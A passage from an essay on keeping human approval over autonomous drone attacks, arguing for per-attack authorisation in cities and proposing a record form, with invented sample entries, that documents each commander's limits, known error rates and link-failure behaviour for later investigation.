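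A better reason to keep approval of each attack in a street is that limits set before launch go out of date too quickly, which would be true even if the software were excellent. Two squads may be 30 metres apart and moving from room to room, so a drone with a 40-metre navigation error can't determine which side of the boundary it is on. If jamming prevents approval, the drone should not attack, and the squad will have to use its rifles and grenades. Soldiers can at least stop firing if they learn of a mistake over the radio, as Ramos did.

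The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, while Thibeau wants a person to authorise each attack in a crowded city. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that such weapons could make the use of force more ethical if they are designed responsibly and have suitable control measures. The remaining dispute is mostly about the ground in between, such as trenches, woods and the edges of villages, and about who decides how to classify a particular village, since a commander who needs the weapon has a reason to call it empty.

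The Cipher Brief article recommends settling some of this in advance. For each type of mission, an armed force would write a short statement of where people come into the decision, why, and what trade-offs this involves in speed, the force's own survivability and the risk of escalation. It would reserve individual approval for slow, high-stakes decisions. A brigade that wanted to apply the approach for the open sea to a village would have to explain why its case was different.

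### What to write down

If a commander approves limits, the record has to show those limits and what she knew when she set them. Under Carey's proposal, every boundary would have an author, a rating, a time of issue and an expiry. Investigators could then ask whether the commander classified the area correctly, whether the weapon deserved its rating, and whether the mission justified the permission. The version of the record below uses invented entries and adds what Okafor would need near her own troops.

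| Entry | Example | What it lets an investigator check |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Captain Ruth Okafor, 05:40 | Who can explain the decision |
| Limits | Armoured vehicles on 2 km of road north of the canal, 06:00 to 06:20, at most three attacks | Whether the drone did only what she permitted |
| Friendly positions | Nearest group 900 m south of the road, confirmed by radio at 05:36 | Whether she knew where her soldiers were |
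| Software | Version 4.2, installed on 3 May | Whether the tests apply to this drone |
| Known error rates | One wrong target in 40 attacks in dry weather; not tested against decoys; certified by Major Lind | What risk she accepted, and who vouched for the figure |
| If the link fails | Continue until 06:20, then land | Whether anyone could have stopped it |

The words "not tested against decoys" may be the most useful on the form. A single error rate overstates what anyone knows, and Okafor can't allow for a gap that nobody tells her about. The last entry matters for a similar reason. Deveraux reads the current US directive as requiring a weapon that can't finish its mission within its limits to get new instructions, return to base or destroy itself. He notes that this burdens units with poor communications, but those units are also the most likely to find that something has changed since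 launch.

To avoid a mistake like the one in Zabul, she should receive the form before she decides, with the friendly positions filled in by someone who has just checked them. Software could stop a boundary from loading if it overlaps a reported friendly position, but it couldn't catch an overlap with a position that nobody had reported.

Investigators will also need the drone's own log, because the form records only what Okafor permitted. Deveraux doubts that engineers will always be able to explain why a weapon chose a target, and expects armies to rely more on auditing afterwards. He proposes a central database of mishaps, like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety, so that testers and other units learn about each mistake.

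Such a database should include near misses and uneventful missions too. If a drone circles a friendly squad for ten seconds and then flies on, the next commander ought to know. Each time the same software passes friendly troops without attacking them, a careful log adds to the 1,200 trials one more, conducted under conditions that no test range can fully reproduce.
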